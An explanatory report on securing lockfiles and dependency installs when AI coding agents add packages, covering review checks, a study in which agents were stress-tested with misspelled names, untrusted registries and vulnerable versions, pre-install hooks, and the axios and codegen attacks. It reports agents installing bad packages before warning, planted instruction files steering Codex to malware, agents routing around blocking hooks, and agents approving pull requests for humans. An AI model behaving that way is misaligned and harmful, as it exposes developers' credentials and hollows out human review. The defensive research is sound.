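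All the new versions are within the allowed ranges, so npm reports nothing unusual. TkDodo argues that version numbers don't reliably indicate compatibility, especially below 1.0.0, and TkDodo's blog depended on 362 packages with versions below 1.0.0. A developer would have to test the whole program again after regenerating a lockfile.

A better way to resolve a lockfile conflict is to first resolve any conflict in `package.json`, then take the lockfile from the main branch and run `npm install`, which adds only what the branch needs. npm can also resolve a conflicted lockfile by itself once the manifest is right. An agent can use either method. A reviewer who finds dozens of unexplained upgrades should ask for one of these repairs instead of approving the upgrades one at a time.

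Regenerating a lockfile can do harm before a reviewer sees the result. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, describes such a case in *Supply chain attacks every other morning*. A coding agent decided to update the lockfile of an experimental Python project that used LiteLLM, a package for connecting to language models. Attackers had just published a malicious release of LiteLLM, and the update downloaded and ran the malware. The company noticed only because the machine was unusually busy.

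A long lockfile diff can come from one legitimate update as well as from regeneration. The instructions for *lockvet* (2026), a program that summarizes lockfile diffs, include examples of this. In the main one, an upgrade of the web framework Express comes with changes to 64 packages, only three of them direct dependencies. In another, a routine patch update to a Rust package added seven transitive packages, one of which had a security advisory, apparently because it is unmaintained rather than because it has a known flaw.

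lockvet labels each changed package as a direct dependency or names the package that brought it in, so it does much of the work for the third question. It also reports how old each release is and whether an update has gained an install script. An AI agent builds and maintains lockvet, so a team may want to review the tool itself before giving it access to private code.

### What automated checks catch

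Programs can answer some of the four questions more reliably than a tired reviewer. The next table shows what five common checks would report about the worked example:

| Check | Is `qr-sketch` unnecessary? | Unrelated `timegrid` upgrade | Substituted `zonetable` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source allowlist | Not checked | Missed | Caught |
| Advisory lookup | Not checked | Caught only if 1.6.2 has a public advisory | Probably missed |
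| Resolving again and comparing | Not checked | Caught | Caught |
| Required owner | Depends on the owner | Depends on the owner | Depends on the owner |
| Frozen install | Not checked | Missed | Caught only if the package manager blocks the address |

According to its documentation, *lockfile-lint* can accept only certain hosts, require encrypted downloads, and check that each URL matches the package's name. If only npm's registry were allowed, it would reject the new `zonetable` entry. It reads npm and Yarn lockfiles but not pnpm's.

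The program's integrity option checks only that each entry has a SHA-512 hash, not that the hash is the right one for the package, so the substituted `zonetable` would pass. If a project with one dependency on GitHub adds `github.com` to its accepted hosts, the program will accept archives from any repository there, including the one Tal used. Allowing only the address the project needs is safer.

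An allowlist doesn't filter out packages on the approved registry, which also hosts most malware and packages with misspelled names. Because lockfile-lint can read its settings from the project's own files, a pull request could change a dependency and loosen the rules at the same time. Command-line options override those settings, but the build file that contains the command needs protection too.

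GitLab publishes a similar tool that checks whether the entries in a `yarn.lock` file resolve correctly.

GitHub's *Dependency review* describes a feature that turns manifest and lockfile changes into a readable list. The list includes transitive packages and shows each release's date, how many projects use the package, and any known vulnerabilities. A related automated check fails if a pull request adds a vulnerable version, but the failure blocks merging only if the repository's owner has made the check required. By default, the check ignores vulnerabilities in packages that a project uses only for development. This default matters for agents because the packages they add lean towards testing and development tools, which run on machines that may hold credentials.

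A lookup can't find a problem that nobody has reported yet, and it may check the wrong package. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts paused for malware advisories* (2022) explained that the alert service did not check whether a package came from a private registry, so users received warnings about malicious public packages that shared names with their private ones. GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) announced the return of malware alerts as an option and said that such false matches could still occur. If dependency review also matches by name and version, it would find the clean record of the real `zonetable` 3.1.0 and report no problem with the substitute.

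The malware data has improved since then. In July 2026, GitHub began importing malware reports from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation (*Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems*, 2026). Dependabot's malware alerts cover packages that a project already has, so they can arrive after the merge.

**Resolving again and comparing.** The reviewer, or a script, takes the lockfile from the main branch and the manifest from the pull request, runs `npm install --package-lock-only --ignore-scripts`, and compares the result with the proposed lockfile. The regenerated lockfile should contain the four packages for ticket codes, but it would still have `timegrid` at 1.4.0 and the old address for `zonetable`, so the comparison would show both anomalies.

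The script needs to start from the main branch's lockfile. If it started from the one in the pull request, npm would keep the altered entries, because their versions still satisfy the manifest. Starting with no lockfile would upgrade everything. Of the two Rust developers who told Gamage and colleagues about this kind of check, one repeats the contributor's manifest edit and looks for the same lockfile change, which is a sound test. The other runs `cargo update`, which can also pick up unrelated new releases and make an honest contribution look suspicious.

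Even a good comparison can give a false alarm if `inkwell` 1.1.5 comes out between the agent's install and the check, because the two lockfiles will then differ. Setting npm's `--before` option to the time of the agent's install can avoid this. A match doesn't show that a package is safe, since resolving a misspelled name or a malicious release a second time gives the same bad package.

*Maven-Lockfile* (2025) automates a version of this for Java. When a pull request changes the manifest or lockfile, it generates a new lockfile and adds it to the pull request. Otherwise, it checks the existing lockfile and fails the build if the file is wrong. Regenerating the lockfile removes hand-edited entries, but a reviewer still needs to check the new one because nobody chose its versions.

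A project can require designated owners to approve any change to its manifest or lockfile. This sends the decision to someone who knows the project, but the record shows only that the approval came from their account.

*Who Approved This?* (2026) studied a small financial technology company whose developers used coding agents. The lead developer's account approved 88 of the engineers' pull requests, all through agent sessions. The engineers' own approvals also came from agents. After the company began requiring approval, reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests, up from 2.7%. Other parts of the process changed at the same time, and this rate doesn't measure how closely anyone read the code.

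Agent review was of some use there. One engineer used agents to review agents' work but checked their findings by hand, and caught a test that failed in three of five runs on his machine even though the automated build had passed. A company that wants a person to read dependency changes still needs a rule against agents approving them and a way to enforce it.

A frozen install with `npm ci` catches a manifest edit that is missing from the lockfile, but it accepts the `timegrid` upgrade because the two files agree. Some projects also check whether an install has modified the lockfile. OpenTelemetry's *Supply-chain security*, the rules for that software-monitoring project's website, includes a warning for when this happens. The warning would expose a build that was using a floating install by mistake.

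GitHub recommends requiring every change to a protected branch to go through a pull request and pass checks. Without that rule, anyone with write access can push a lockfile change directly to the main branch, and the pull request checks won't run.

### How often anyone looks

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often people or AI reviewers examine lockfile diffs. The closest evidence is the small set of interviews by Gamage and colleagues. Larger studies of review in general suggest that agents' pull requests often get little human attention, but they don't show which files reviewers opened.

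*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of agents' pull requests receive no review comments, compared with 37.9% of humans'. The gap is smaller in an average project, where 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of humans' are merged with no human review.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and people in the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had some recorded review, slightly more than the humans' did. But the reviewers were often agents themselves:

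| Who reviewed it | Reviewed pull requests by agents | Reviewed pull requests by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Agents and humans | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Humans only | 8.1% | 25.2% |

These figures imply that about 30% of all the agents' pull requests had a recorded human review. But about a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent. Both studies rely on GitHub records, so they miss maintainers who read a diff carefully and merge it without comment.

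It is also unclear whether the harbour developer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking her own work when she reads her agent's pull request. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* shows that the trend in independent review reverses depending on how such developers are counted. For dependencies, she is closer to an independent reviewer, since she never asked for `qr-sketch` and may first learn of it from the diff. But she also wants her ticket codes finished, which gives her a reason to approve the pull request.

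Reviewers don't often comment on dependencies. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) used a language model to sort about 19,000 review comments on agents' pull requests by topic. Only 3.3% fell in the category that covers dependencies, imports and general tidying. Many of the pull requests probably changed no dependencies, so the low share doesn't prove that reviewers neglect them. Siddiq and colleagues found that security-related pull requests by agents received more than twice as many comments as others, but that reviewers often settled configuration changes faster. A version update looks more like a configuration change than like new security code, so reviewers may settle it quickly too.

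GitHub's Copilot code review skips dependency files, including `package.json`, `package-lock.json`, `yarn.lock`, `Cargo.lock` and `go.sum`. A team that relies on it to review agents' work gets no comments on the dependency diff and could easily mistake that for approval.

Human reviewers may also have less time for each diff. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* cites a report from one company where AI tools roughly doubled the number of pull requests per engineer. Even with automated review, the load on each remaining human reviewer also roughly doubled.

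In March 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Axios, a popular JavaScript package for making web requests. GitGuardian found the first public project updating to it five minutes later, through a change made by Dependabot. It counted 154 pull requests from update bots that moved projects to the malicious version. Projects merged 95 of them, including 50 that a bot merged with no person involved. One project merged the update 16 minutes after the bot proposed it. These were scheduled updates, not coding agents' choices, but an agent's update would produce the same kind of diff, with a new version number, address and hash for a package that the project already trusted.

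## Checks before an agent installs a package

Rejecting the pull request keeps `qr-sketch` out of the shared codebase, but by then the agent has already run the package on the developer's machine. Protecting that machine and its credentials requires a check before the install.

### Why review comes too late for the agent's machine

In November 2026, attackers hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework, a Python package for building AI agents, and published two malicious versions on PyPI in about half an hour (Fadilpašić, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, 2026). According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, the malware ran every time Python started and looked for secrets for Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub Actions. An agent working on a Python project starts Python repeatedly, and turning off install scripts would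 not stop code that runs when Python starts.

Other malware acts sooner. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) describes research by the security company Qualys on packages that stole cloud credentials during installation. The theft succeeded even if somebody cancelled the install after the script had started. Deleting the package doesn't undo the theft, so Trent advises treating the machine as already breached. A reviewer who rejects a malicious package should therefore also ask the developer to replace every credential that the agent's machine could access.

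*Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) warns that models recommend nonexistent packages and old, vulnerable versions of real ones, and advises checking a model's output before merging it. But by then an agent has usually installed the package. Guidance from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, recommends that before running `pip install` or `npm install`, users confirm that the package exists, belongs to the intended project, and has plausible maintainers and download history.

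Bagmar and Saraf use the term "install gap" for the lack of any check on a package's name, source or version between the moment somebody reads an install instruction and the moment the package's code runs. They argue that this has been tolerable because developers glance at the command before running it and may notice an odd name or address. When an agent runs the command, that glance is lost. They didn't test any people, so nobody knows how often the glance helps.

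### Twelve projects with something wrong in them

Bagmar and Saraf wrote twelve test scenarios in June 2026 to measure the gap. Each was an ordinary-looking Python project with working code and one problem in its setup files, such as the README or the list of requirements. They asked agents to set up the project and install its dependencies, without mentioning security. They tested nine combinations of harness and model, using seven models and four harnesses (Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor).

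An agent was counted as catching a problem only if it avoided the bad package, or warned about it, before running the install. A later warning counted as a failure because a malicious package would already have run. In the main tests of wrong names, agents ran 91 bad installs and flagged the problem afterwards in 68 of them.

The table adds up the runs of all nine combinations:

| What was wrong | Runs in which the agent caught it |
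|---|---|
| Name: a plain misspelling | 538 of 540 |
| Name: a plausible variant, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 |
| Name: a misspelling with an innocent-sounding explanation | 234 of 270 |
| Name: two project files disagree | 90 of 90 |
| Name: 377 misspellings in one file | 44 of 90 |
| Source: an extra registry that also serves a genuine internal package | 55 of 90 |
| Source: an untrusted registry in the setup instructions | 47 of 180 |
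| Source: an untrusted registry set in a requirements or settings file | 55 of 180 |
| Version: a publicly known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |
| A package suggested by an error message | 90 of 90 |

Agents nearly always corrected plain misspellings of package names. They had more trouble with wrong names that looked plausible, like `qrsketch` for `qr-sketch`. Cursor accounted for 28 of the 53 failures on such names. Stronger models were not always safer. In Claude Code, the small model Haiku 4.5 caught 23 of 30, while the larger Sonnet 4.6 caught 19. Agents were no more cautious when a file contained 377 misspellings.

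**Untrusted sources.** Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught all 50 attacks that used an untrusted source. The other eight combinations of model and coding tool together caught 107 of 400, or 27%. In one scenario, Opus downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it, and found code that collected secrets. Agents that failed usually treated the extra registry as a normal setting, which it often is, since many companies keep their own packages on a private registry. By a rough count, Bagmar and Saraf found pip's option for adding a registry in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub.

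**Vulnerable versions.** Every combination installed the vulnerable version in every run. One of the ten versions was `cryptography` 41.0.3, which the models in Wang and colleagues' study also tended to choose. Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability, but only after installing the package, in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The other seven combinations never mentioned it. A late warning is more useful here than with malware, because a vulnerable package does no harm until somebody exploits it, and the developer can still update before release.

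Agents refused every package suggested by an error message but accepted equally bad instructions from a README. They seem to trust the project's own files more than a program's output, which is a problem if an attacker can edit those files through a pull request.

A smaller test on npm and Cargo found the same weakness in checking package sources. Only Opus 4.8 refused an untrusted registry before installing, and only when the registry was on an outside server. The agents checked package names less reliably than in Python. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both installed a misspelled npm package that Opus caught.

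Most of the source attacks used a single example, repeated ten times, so the exact percentages would probably change with other examples. Newer models may also do better. More importantly, none of the twelve scenarios covers a malicious release of a real package, such as the Agent Framework attack or a malicious `timegrid` 1.6.3.

### Changing only the harness

Bagmar and Saraf then gave the same model the same project in two different harnesses. In both comparisons the project directed the agent to an untrusted registry. The first registry was on the agent's own machine and the second was on an outside server:

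| Model and registry | Caught in Claude Code | Caught in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, registry on the same machine | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6, registry on an outside server | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Each harness did much better in one of the comparisons, so neither is simply safer. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. A team therefore can't assume that a model that did well in one harness will do well in another.

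The cause of the differences is less clear. Bagmar and Saraf credit Claude Code's result to its pause for approval before each command, which lets the model reconsider. They credit Copilot CLI's result to built-in security instructions that make the model less likely to trust outside servers. But the two harnesses differ in many ways, and the experiment changed all these differences at once. The runs were also automated, so no person was there to approve anything.

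A later experiment casts some doubt on the explanation about pausing. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked agents to install six research programs and recorded whether they looked at evidence of where the software came from, such as a signature or a signed statement from the build system. One harness required approval before each command, with a script approving every request, and the other ran commands directly. Agents opened such evidence before deciding in 3 of 960 trials with the approval step and 6 of 960 without it. No agent ran a command to verify it.

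The two studies measured different behaviors, looking for a signature and noticing a suspicious address, but Shan's result suggests that an approval step does little if nobody ever refuses. Paying for a better model didn't help either. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model in the study at about $1 per trial, opened no evidence in 50 trials. Shan concludes that verification has to be built into the harness. Most of the installs failed because the trials ran without network access, so agents might behave differently in normal use.

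### A check that runs before the install

Bagmar and Saraf built such a check for Claude Code, in about 400 lines of Python. It is a hook that reads each `pip install` command before it runs and blocks the command if any of seven tests fails:

- Three tests cover the package's name: whether it is suspiciously close to a popular name, whether it exists on PyPI, and whether its first release is less than 30 days old.
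- Three cover the source: whether the command, a requirements file or pip's settings point to an unapproved registry.
- One looks up the requested version in a database of known vulnerabilities, and blocks it only if a fixed version is available.

The hook caught 10 of the 11 scenarios it covers, including the vulnerable versions that every agent had installed. It missed the package suggested by an error message, because that package exists on PyPI and nothing about it looked wrong. The agents caught that case every time by noticing that no project file mentioned the package, which is a good reason to use both the hook and the agents' own checks.

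The hook seldom blocks popular packages by mistake. Its name and source tests flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, each because its name is one letter away from another popular package's. False alarms may be more common among new and obscure packages, which this sample didn't include.

The score of 10 out of 11 is weak evidence of how well the hook would stop new attacks, because Bagmar and Saraf wrote it with these scenarios in mind and tested it on the same ones. They acknowledge this, and also that an attacker who knows about the hook could look for ways around it.

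The hook also reads only the command, not the packages that resolution will choose. An npm version would detect `qr-sketch` in `npm install qr-sketch` but not `pixelpack` or its install script. If the agent wrote `qr-sketch` into the manifest and then ran a plain `npm install`, the command would contain no package name. Sharma and colleagues' YUL covers part of this gap by checking manifest edits as well as commands. Bagmar and Saraf recommend that a production version check everything resolution selects.

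Even that would not stop a malicious `timegrid` 1.6.3 on its first day, before anyone has published an advisory. The age test doesn't help because it measures age from the package's first release, which was years ago, instead of from the new version's release.

### A safer order of work

A lockfile makes it possible to check everything resolution selects, because npm can work out the full set of packages without running any of their code. For `ferry-board`, the order of work could be:

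1. Before the agent starts, the harness runs `npm ci --ignore-scripts` with the main branch's lockfile. The agent begins with packages that the team has already accepted.
2. When the agent wants `qr-sketch`, it runs `npm install qr-sketch --package-lock-only --ignore-scripts`. npm updates the manifest and lockfile but installs nothing.
3. A program checks every changed lockfile entry for its registry, its name, known vulnerabilities and changes that the manifest doesn't explain.
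4. A person approves or rejects the new packages.
5. The harness runs `npm ci` in an environment that holds no secrets, with only the approved install scripts allowed. The agent tests its work there.
6. The finished pull request gets its usual review.

At step 3 the program can detect `qr-sketch`, `pixelpack`, `bytegrid` and `inkwell`. At step 4 the developer considers these four new packages, with no other code to read, and if she says no, there is nothing to clean up. The agent must wait for her answer but can work on something else in the meantime. If Twist and Zhang's count of new dependencies is even roughly right, most tasks would never reach this step.

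The approval request should list all the packages to be installed, because the command alone doesn't. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a developer's machine has no network access by default and asks before running a command that needs it. Codex would therefore stop at `npm install qr-sketch`, but a developer who sees only that command has no reason to think about `pixelpack`. Codex can also send these requests to a second agent. OpenAI's list of what that agent looks for includes data theft and destructive actions but doesn't mention package names or registries.

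Step 2 needs more care in Python because resolving dependencies can execute untrusted code. Some packages must run their own build code before a resolver can determine their dependencies. pip's `--only-binary :all:` option avoids this by accepting only prebuilt archives, but it also excludes any package that doesn't have one.

According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex's cloud service runs setup scripts with full internet access, and the agent then works offline by default. The service provides secrets during setup and removes them before the agent starts. However, packages are also installed during setup, so a malicious install script could read the secrets and send them anywhere. A project that uses this service should give setup as few secrets as it can and install only from a reviewed lockfile.

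It is hard to keep every secret out of the environment, because a private registry needs a password and the agent may need a key to reach its own model. OpenAI warns that if Codex has full access inside a container, a malicious project can steal anything in that container, including Codex's own credentials. For agents that customers run in their own environments, OpenAI recommends a credential broker, a separate program that adds the password to approved outgoing requests so that it never enters the environment. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, suggests in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* using short-lived credentials that cover only the current task, so that a thief has less time to use them and less to gain.

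Limiting network access to a few approved hosts also helps because it leaves malware fewer places to send stolen data, though malware can still use any approved host that accepts uploads. No published study seems to have tested this order of work as a whole, so the case for it rests on the weaknesses of the alternatives.

### Written instructions and enforced rules

The harbour developer could describe this order of work in an instruction file that the agent reads at the start of each session, or she could have the harness enforce it. Writing instructions is much easier, and OpenSSF (2025) offers sample text. The sample includes "Do not add dependencies that may be malicious or hallucinated", along with instructions to use well-known packages, avoid unnecessary ones and prefer the latest stable release.

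OpenSSF's advice is sensible, but some of it is hard to follow. The sample text doesn't explain how to recognize a malicious package, and an agent that already could wouldn't need the instruction to avoid one. Preferring the latest release helps with old vulnerabilities, but after a hijacking the latest release is the malicious one. The agent is also told to "run or simulate" security scanners, but a simulated scan can't find a vulnerability that the model doesn't already know about. OpenSSF bases its recommendations on expert opinion and published literature, and invites people to experiment with them.

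Bagmar and Saraf measured what instructions can do. They gave three Codex models increasingly specific security advice and tested each level on two of the attacks, with 15 runs per result:

| Instruction | Caught a hidden registry | Caught a vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify package names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Flag any registry other than PyPI | 93% | 0% |

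The instructions worked well for the problem they described but had no effect on the other one. When Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet 4.6 to check versions for known vulnerabilities, it refused the vulnerable package in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. Timing also mattered, since in another test Sonnet installed a malicious package in all 10 runs, then identified it in all 10 when asked for a quick security review. So the models can often identify a danger when prompted, but a team has to anticipate each one and write it down.

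An agent may not follow even a good instruction. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code's instruction files as context, not enforced configuration, and does not guarantee that Claude will comply, especially if instructions are vague or contradict each other. It recommends a hook for anything that must happen every time.

OWASP relies more on enforcement. It recommends blocking packages below a minimum age, keeping a list of approved packages, and flagging unexpected lockfile changes. It suggests enforcing the age rule with either a hook before the install or a check during the automated build. The hook is better for an agent because the build check starts only after the agent has installed the package and pushed its work.

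Attackers can also use instruction files to make an agent install a malicious package. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes one such file, found in a Downloads folder, that was written to make Codex do this. OWASP advises reviewing changes to instruction files as carefully as changes to the build system, and requiring approval before an agent edits its own instruction files.

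Enforced rules need the same protection, because a hook is of little use if the agent can delete it or a pull request can switch it off. Codex's default sandbox makes the project's `.codex` settings folder read-only for the agent, and companies can set rules for Claude Code in a managed file outside the project. If a hook blocks only certain commands, an agent that can't run `npm install` may fetch the archive some other way to finish the task, without meaning any harm. Network limits are a useful second barrier because they apply to every command.

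For `ferry-board`, the developer could divide the rules like this:

| Rule | How to apply it |
|---|---|
| Install only what the approved lockfile records | A hook that blocks other install commands |
| Use only approved registries | Network limits and a check of the lockfile's addresses |
| Avoid known-vulnerable versions | A database lookup before the install |
| Keep credentials away from packages | An environment that doesn't contain them |
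| Use an existing package if one will do | A written instruction and a reviewer |
| Explain why a new package is needed | A written instruction and a reviewer |

A program can decide the first four without understanding the task. The last two depend on what `ferry-board` is for.

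## What a clean-looking diff can hide

Suppose the harbour developer enforces all of these rules, and her agent proposes an update from `timegrid` 1.4.0 to 1.6.3. The package comes from npm's registry, its name is right, and no database lists a vulnerability in it. The lockfile diff shows a new version, address and hash, as it would for any update. All of this would still be true if an attacker had published 1.6.3 that morning. Even the hash would match, because npm would have recorded the hash of the attacker's archive.

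### What the axios attackers published

About two weeks before the axios attack of March 2026, which update bots helped to spread, someone posing as a company's founder approached Jason Saayman, the package's lead maintainer. The impostor invited him to a convincing Slack workspace with fake staff profiles, and then to a Microsoft Teams meeting. During the call, he saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he took for a Teams component, which gave the attackers control of his machine and his npm credentials. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes at length from the post-mortem in which Saayman describes this. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), Google's analysis, attributes the attack to a financially motivated North Korean group.

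The times below are in UTC and come from the post-mortem, except for the second row, which comes from Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| March 30, 05:57 | The attackers publish `plain-crypto-js` 4.2.0 |
| March 30, 23:59 | They publish `plain-crypto-js` 4.2.1, with a malicious install script |
| March 31, 00:21 | They publish axios 1.14.1, which depends on it |
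| About 01:00 | They publish axios 0.30.4 with the same payload; outsiders begin to notice |
| 01:38 | Another maintainer starts a public warning and contacts npm |
| 03:15 | npm removes both axios versions |
| 03:29 | npm removes `plain-crypto-js` |

By this account, axios 1.14.1 was available for 2 hours and 54 minutes. Tafani-Dereeper puts the removal about 25 minutes later. The attackers also controlled Saayman's GitHub account and used it to delete people's reports of the problem.

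The source code of axios 1.14.1 was identical to that of 1.14.0. The only meaningful change was a new dependency in its manifest, which no axios code ever used. `plain-crypto-js` was a copy of a real package, `crypto-js`, with an install script added. For a project that already used axios 1.14.0, the lockfile diff would have looked roughly like this, leaving out addresses and hashes:

```diff
   "node_modules/axios": {
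-    "version": "1.14.0",
+    "version": "1.14.1",
     "dependencies": {
+      "plain-crypto-js": "^4.2.1"
     }
   },
+  "node_modules/plain-crypto-js": {
+    "version": "4.2.1",
+    "hasInstallScript": true
+  }
```

A careful reviewer of this diff might ask why a patch release of axios, a package for web requests, needs a new cryptography package that runs code during installation. Looking up `plain-crypto-js` would have shown that it was less than a day old. But a check for unexplained lockfile changes would accept the new entry, because it follows from the axios update. The attackers could also have put their code in axios itself, and then the diff would have shown no new package.

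The install script downloaded a backdoor for Windows, macOS or Linux. It then deleted itself and replaced the package's manifest with a copy that didn't list the script. Anyone who inspected `node_modules` afterwards would have found no trace of the script, so the lockfile was better evidence than the installed files.

The damage could have been worse. Tafani-Dereeper found that the Linux backdoor crashed in containers and automated builds after sending the attackers a list of files, and that the Windows backdoor never started taking commands. npm 12, released four months later, would have blocked the install script by default.

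### Who was protected from axios 1.14.1

Nassri (2026), in *The Hidden Blast Radius of the Axios Compromise*, and Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* both conclude that projects with a committed lockfile and `npm ci` were generally protected. The protection depended on how each install chose its versions:

| What somebody ran during the attack | Could it install axios 1.14.1? |
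|---|---|
| `npm ci` with an older lockfile | No |
| Plain `npm install` with an older lockfile that still fitted the manifest | Normally no, because npm reuses the recorded version |
| An install with no lockfile and a range such as `^1.13.6` | Yes |
| A general update, or a new package that needed axios | Yes |
| A tool started with `npx` that the project hadn't installed | Yes, if any of the tool's dependencies accepted it |

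`npx` is npm's command for running a tool without adding it to the project. If the tool isn't already installed, `npx` downloads it and resolves its dependencies when the command runs. Giving an exact version, as in `npx foo@1.2.3`, pins `foo` but not its dependencies. Nassri traced one infection to an automated build that ran a tool this way and then contacted the attackers' server.

Coding agents add to this exposure because people often use `npx` to start MCP servers, small programs that give an agent access to tools and data. Nassri found that many packages in a sample of popular MCP servers and other agent packages allowed the malicious axios 1.14.1. One of them, the automation tool n8n, pinned its own axios dependency to the safe version 1.13.5, but several of its other dependencies used ranges that would have brought in the malicious version.

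Nassri recommends installing such tools in a project with a committed lockfile, then running them with `npx --no --offline`, which prevents npx from downloading anything. In `ferry-board`, this would put the agent's tools under the same two controls as the other packages.

It is hard to tell afterwards who was affected. Once npm had removed the release, the same command produced a clean install again, and few teams keep complete records of what each build installed. In *Batten Down Your Packages*, Vanderlee and Carrera (2026) report that Google helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries, but nobody has published a reliable total.

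### How many installs a three-hour release reaches

A rough calculation shows how much difference the lockfile makes. It assumes that:

- a malicious release is available for exactly three hours of a 24-hour day;
- the team runs 40 installs that day, one every 36 minutes;
- the project's ranges accept the release, and any fresh resolution picks it;
- the team created its lockfile before the attack;
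- no cache, scanner or waiting period gets in the way.

| How the team installs | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 floating installs | 40 × 3/24 | 5 exposures |
| 40 frozen installs from the existing lockfile | The recorded version is older | 0 exposures |
| One lockfile update at a random time | 3/24 | 12.5% chance of taking the release |

The axios window was slightly shorter than three hours, which would give 4.8 exposures and a 12.1% chance.

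Five exposures aren't necessarily five times as bad as one, because they may all be on the same build server, and the first is enough to steal its credentials. The 12.5% applies only to an update that chooses a new version of the affected package. Regenerating the lockfile does this, but adding `qr-sketch` normally doesn't.

If the update does pick up the malicious release and somebody merges it immediately, frozen installs start spreading it. On average, half of the three hours would remain, so two or three of the day's 40 installs would fetch it. After the registry removes the release, `npm ci` fails because it can't find the archive, unless a cache or company mirror still has a copy.

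The risk also grows with the number of projects. If ten projects each make one such update at independent random times that day, the chance that at least one takes the release is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74%. A company whose agents update dependencies all day therefore gets less protection from lockfiles than a company that updates once a month.

### What provenance shows

Provenance is a signed record that links a published package to the source code and build instructions that produced it. According to npm's *Generating provenance statements*, a supported build service such as GitHub Actions creates the record, and a public log keeps a copy that cannot be changed without detection. The command `npm audit signatures` checks the records for a project's installed packages. Many packages don't have one; in the documentation's example, 74 of 1,267 do.

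Provenance records usually come with trusted publishing, which gives the build service short-lived permission to publish so that maintainers don't need to store a long-lived password. The axios project published 1.14.0 this way. Version 1.14.1 came directly from Saayman's account, which by then had a different email address. Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, noted that GitHub had no release matching the new npm version, which was another warning sign.

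Software could have detected the change in how axios was published. Since November 2025, pnpm has offered an optional policy that blocks any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested the policy on 1,997 packages. The policy blocked 1.6% of installs of popular packages and 7.6% of installs of recently updated ones, mostly because maintainers had published fixes for older release lines by hand. One such fix, `semver` 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages.

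False alarms on that scale seem tolerable, but the benefit is limited. Only 17.5% of the attacked packages in npm's malware advisories had an earlier release with stronger evidence, so the policy had nothing to compare in the other cases. Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed incidents with stolen credentials and found that the attackers could have used their existing access to add evidence and get 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the policy.

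### OpenAPI React Query Codegen

In August 2026, an attacker published malware with valid provenance and didn't need to steal anyone's password first. OpenAPI React Query Codegen is a tool that generates JavaScript code for fetching data, with about 150,000 weekly downloads. Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, and Mend.io's *Mini Shai-Hulud hits openapi-react-query-codegen* describe how the attack worked:

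1. The attacker opened a pull request containing a malicious install script.
2. The attacker wrote the comment "npm publish" on it. The project's release process started whenever anybody wrote those words on a pull request.
3. The release process fetched the attacker's code and ran `pnpm install`, which ran the script.
4. The script used the release process's own permission to publish packages on npm.

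Ten malicious versions appeared within 21 minutes, all with valid provenance. The provenance records were accurate because the project's real release process had published the packages. npm's documentation warns that provenance does not guarantee the absence of malicious code, and suggests following the provenance link to audit the source. But the main branch, tags and GitHub releases were unchanged, so a reviewer who followed the link to the repository would have found ordinary code there.

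Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. Wiz's *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen compromised in supply chain attack* (2026) gives about three hours, but Mend.io's more detailed timeline has npm removing them at 04:11 the next morning, about eight hours after the first one appeared. In the calculation above, eight hours would raise the number of exposures from five to 13 and the chance from 12.5% to 33%. Mend.io tells teams to check builds from the 21 minutes when the versions were being published, but by its own timeline they should check builds from the whole eight hours.

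The dependency diff contained little to notice. Mend.io reports that four of the ten versions had no install script and instead hid their command in `binding.gyp`, a file that makes npm start an automatic compile. An update from the clean 3.0.2 to one of these, 3.0.3, would have looked like any other patch release, and a search of the lockfile for install scripts would have missed it. Mend.io warns that turning off install scripts would not have stopped these four. But npm 12 also blocks automatic compiles by default, according to GitHub, so the warning mainly concerns other setups.

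The malware collected cloud and registry credentials and contained the paths of settings files for several coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Mend.io advises affected teams to check those files for unexpected changes, especially new tool servers. Teams that rely on hooks in those settings have even more reason to check.

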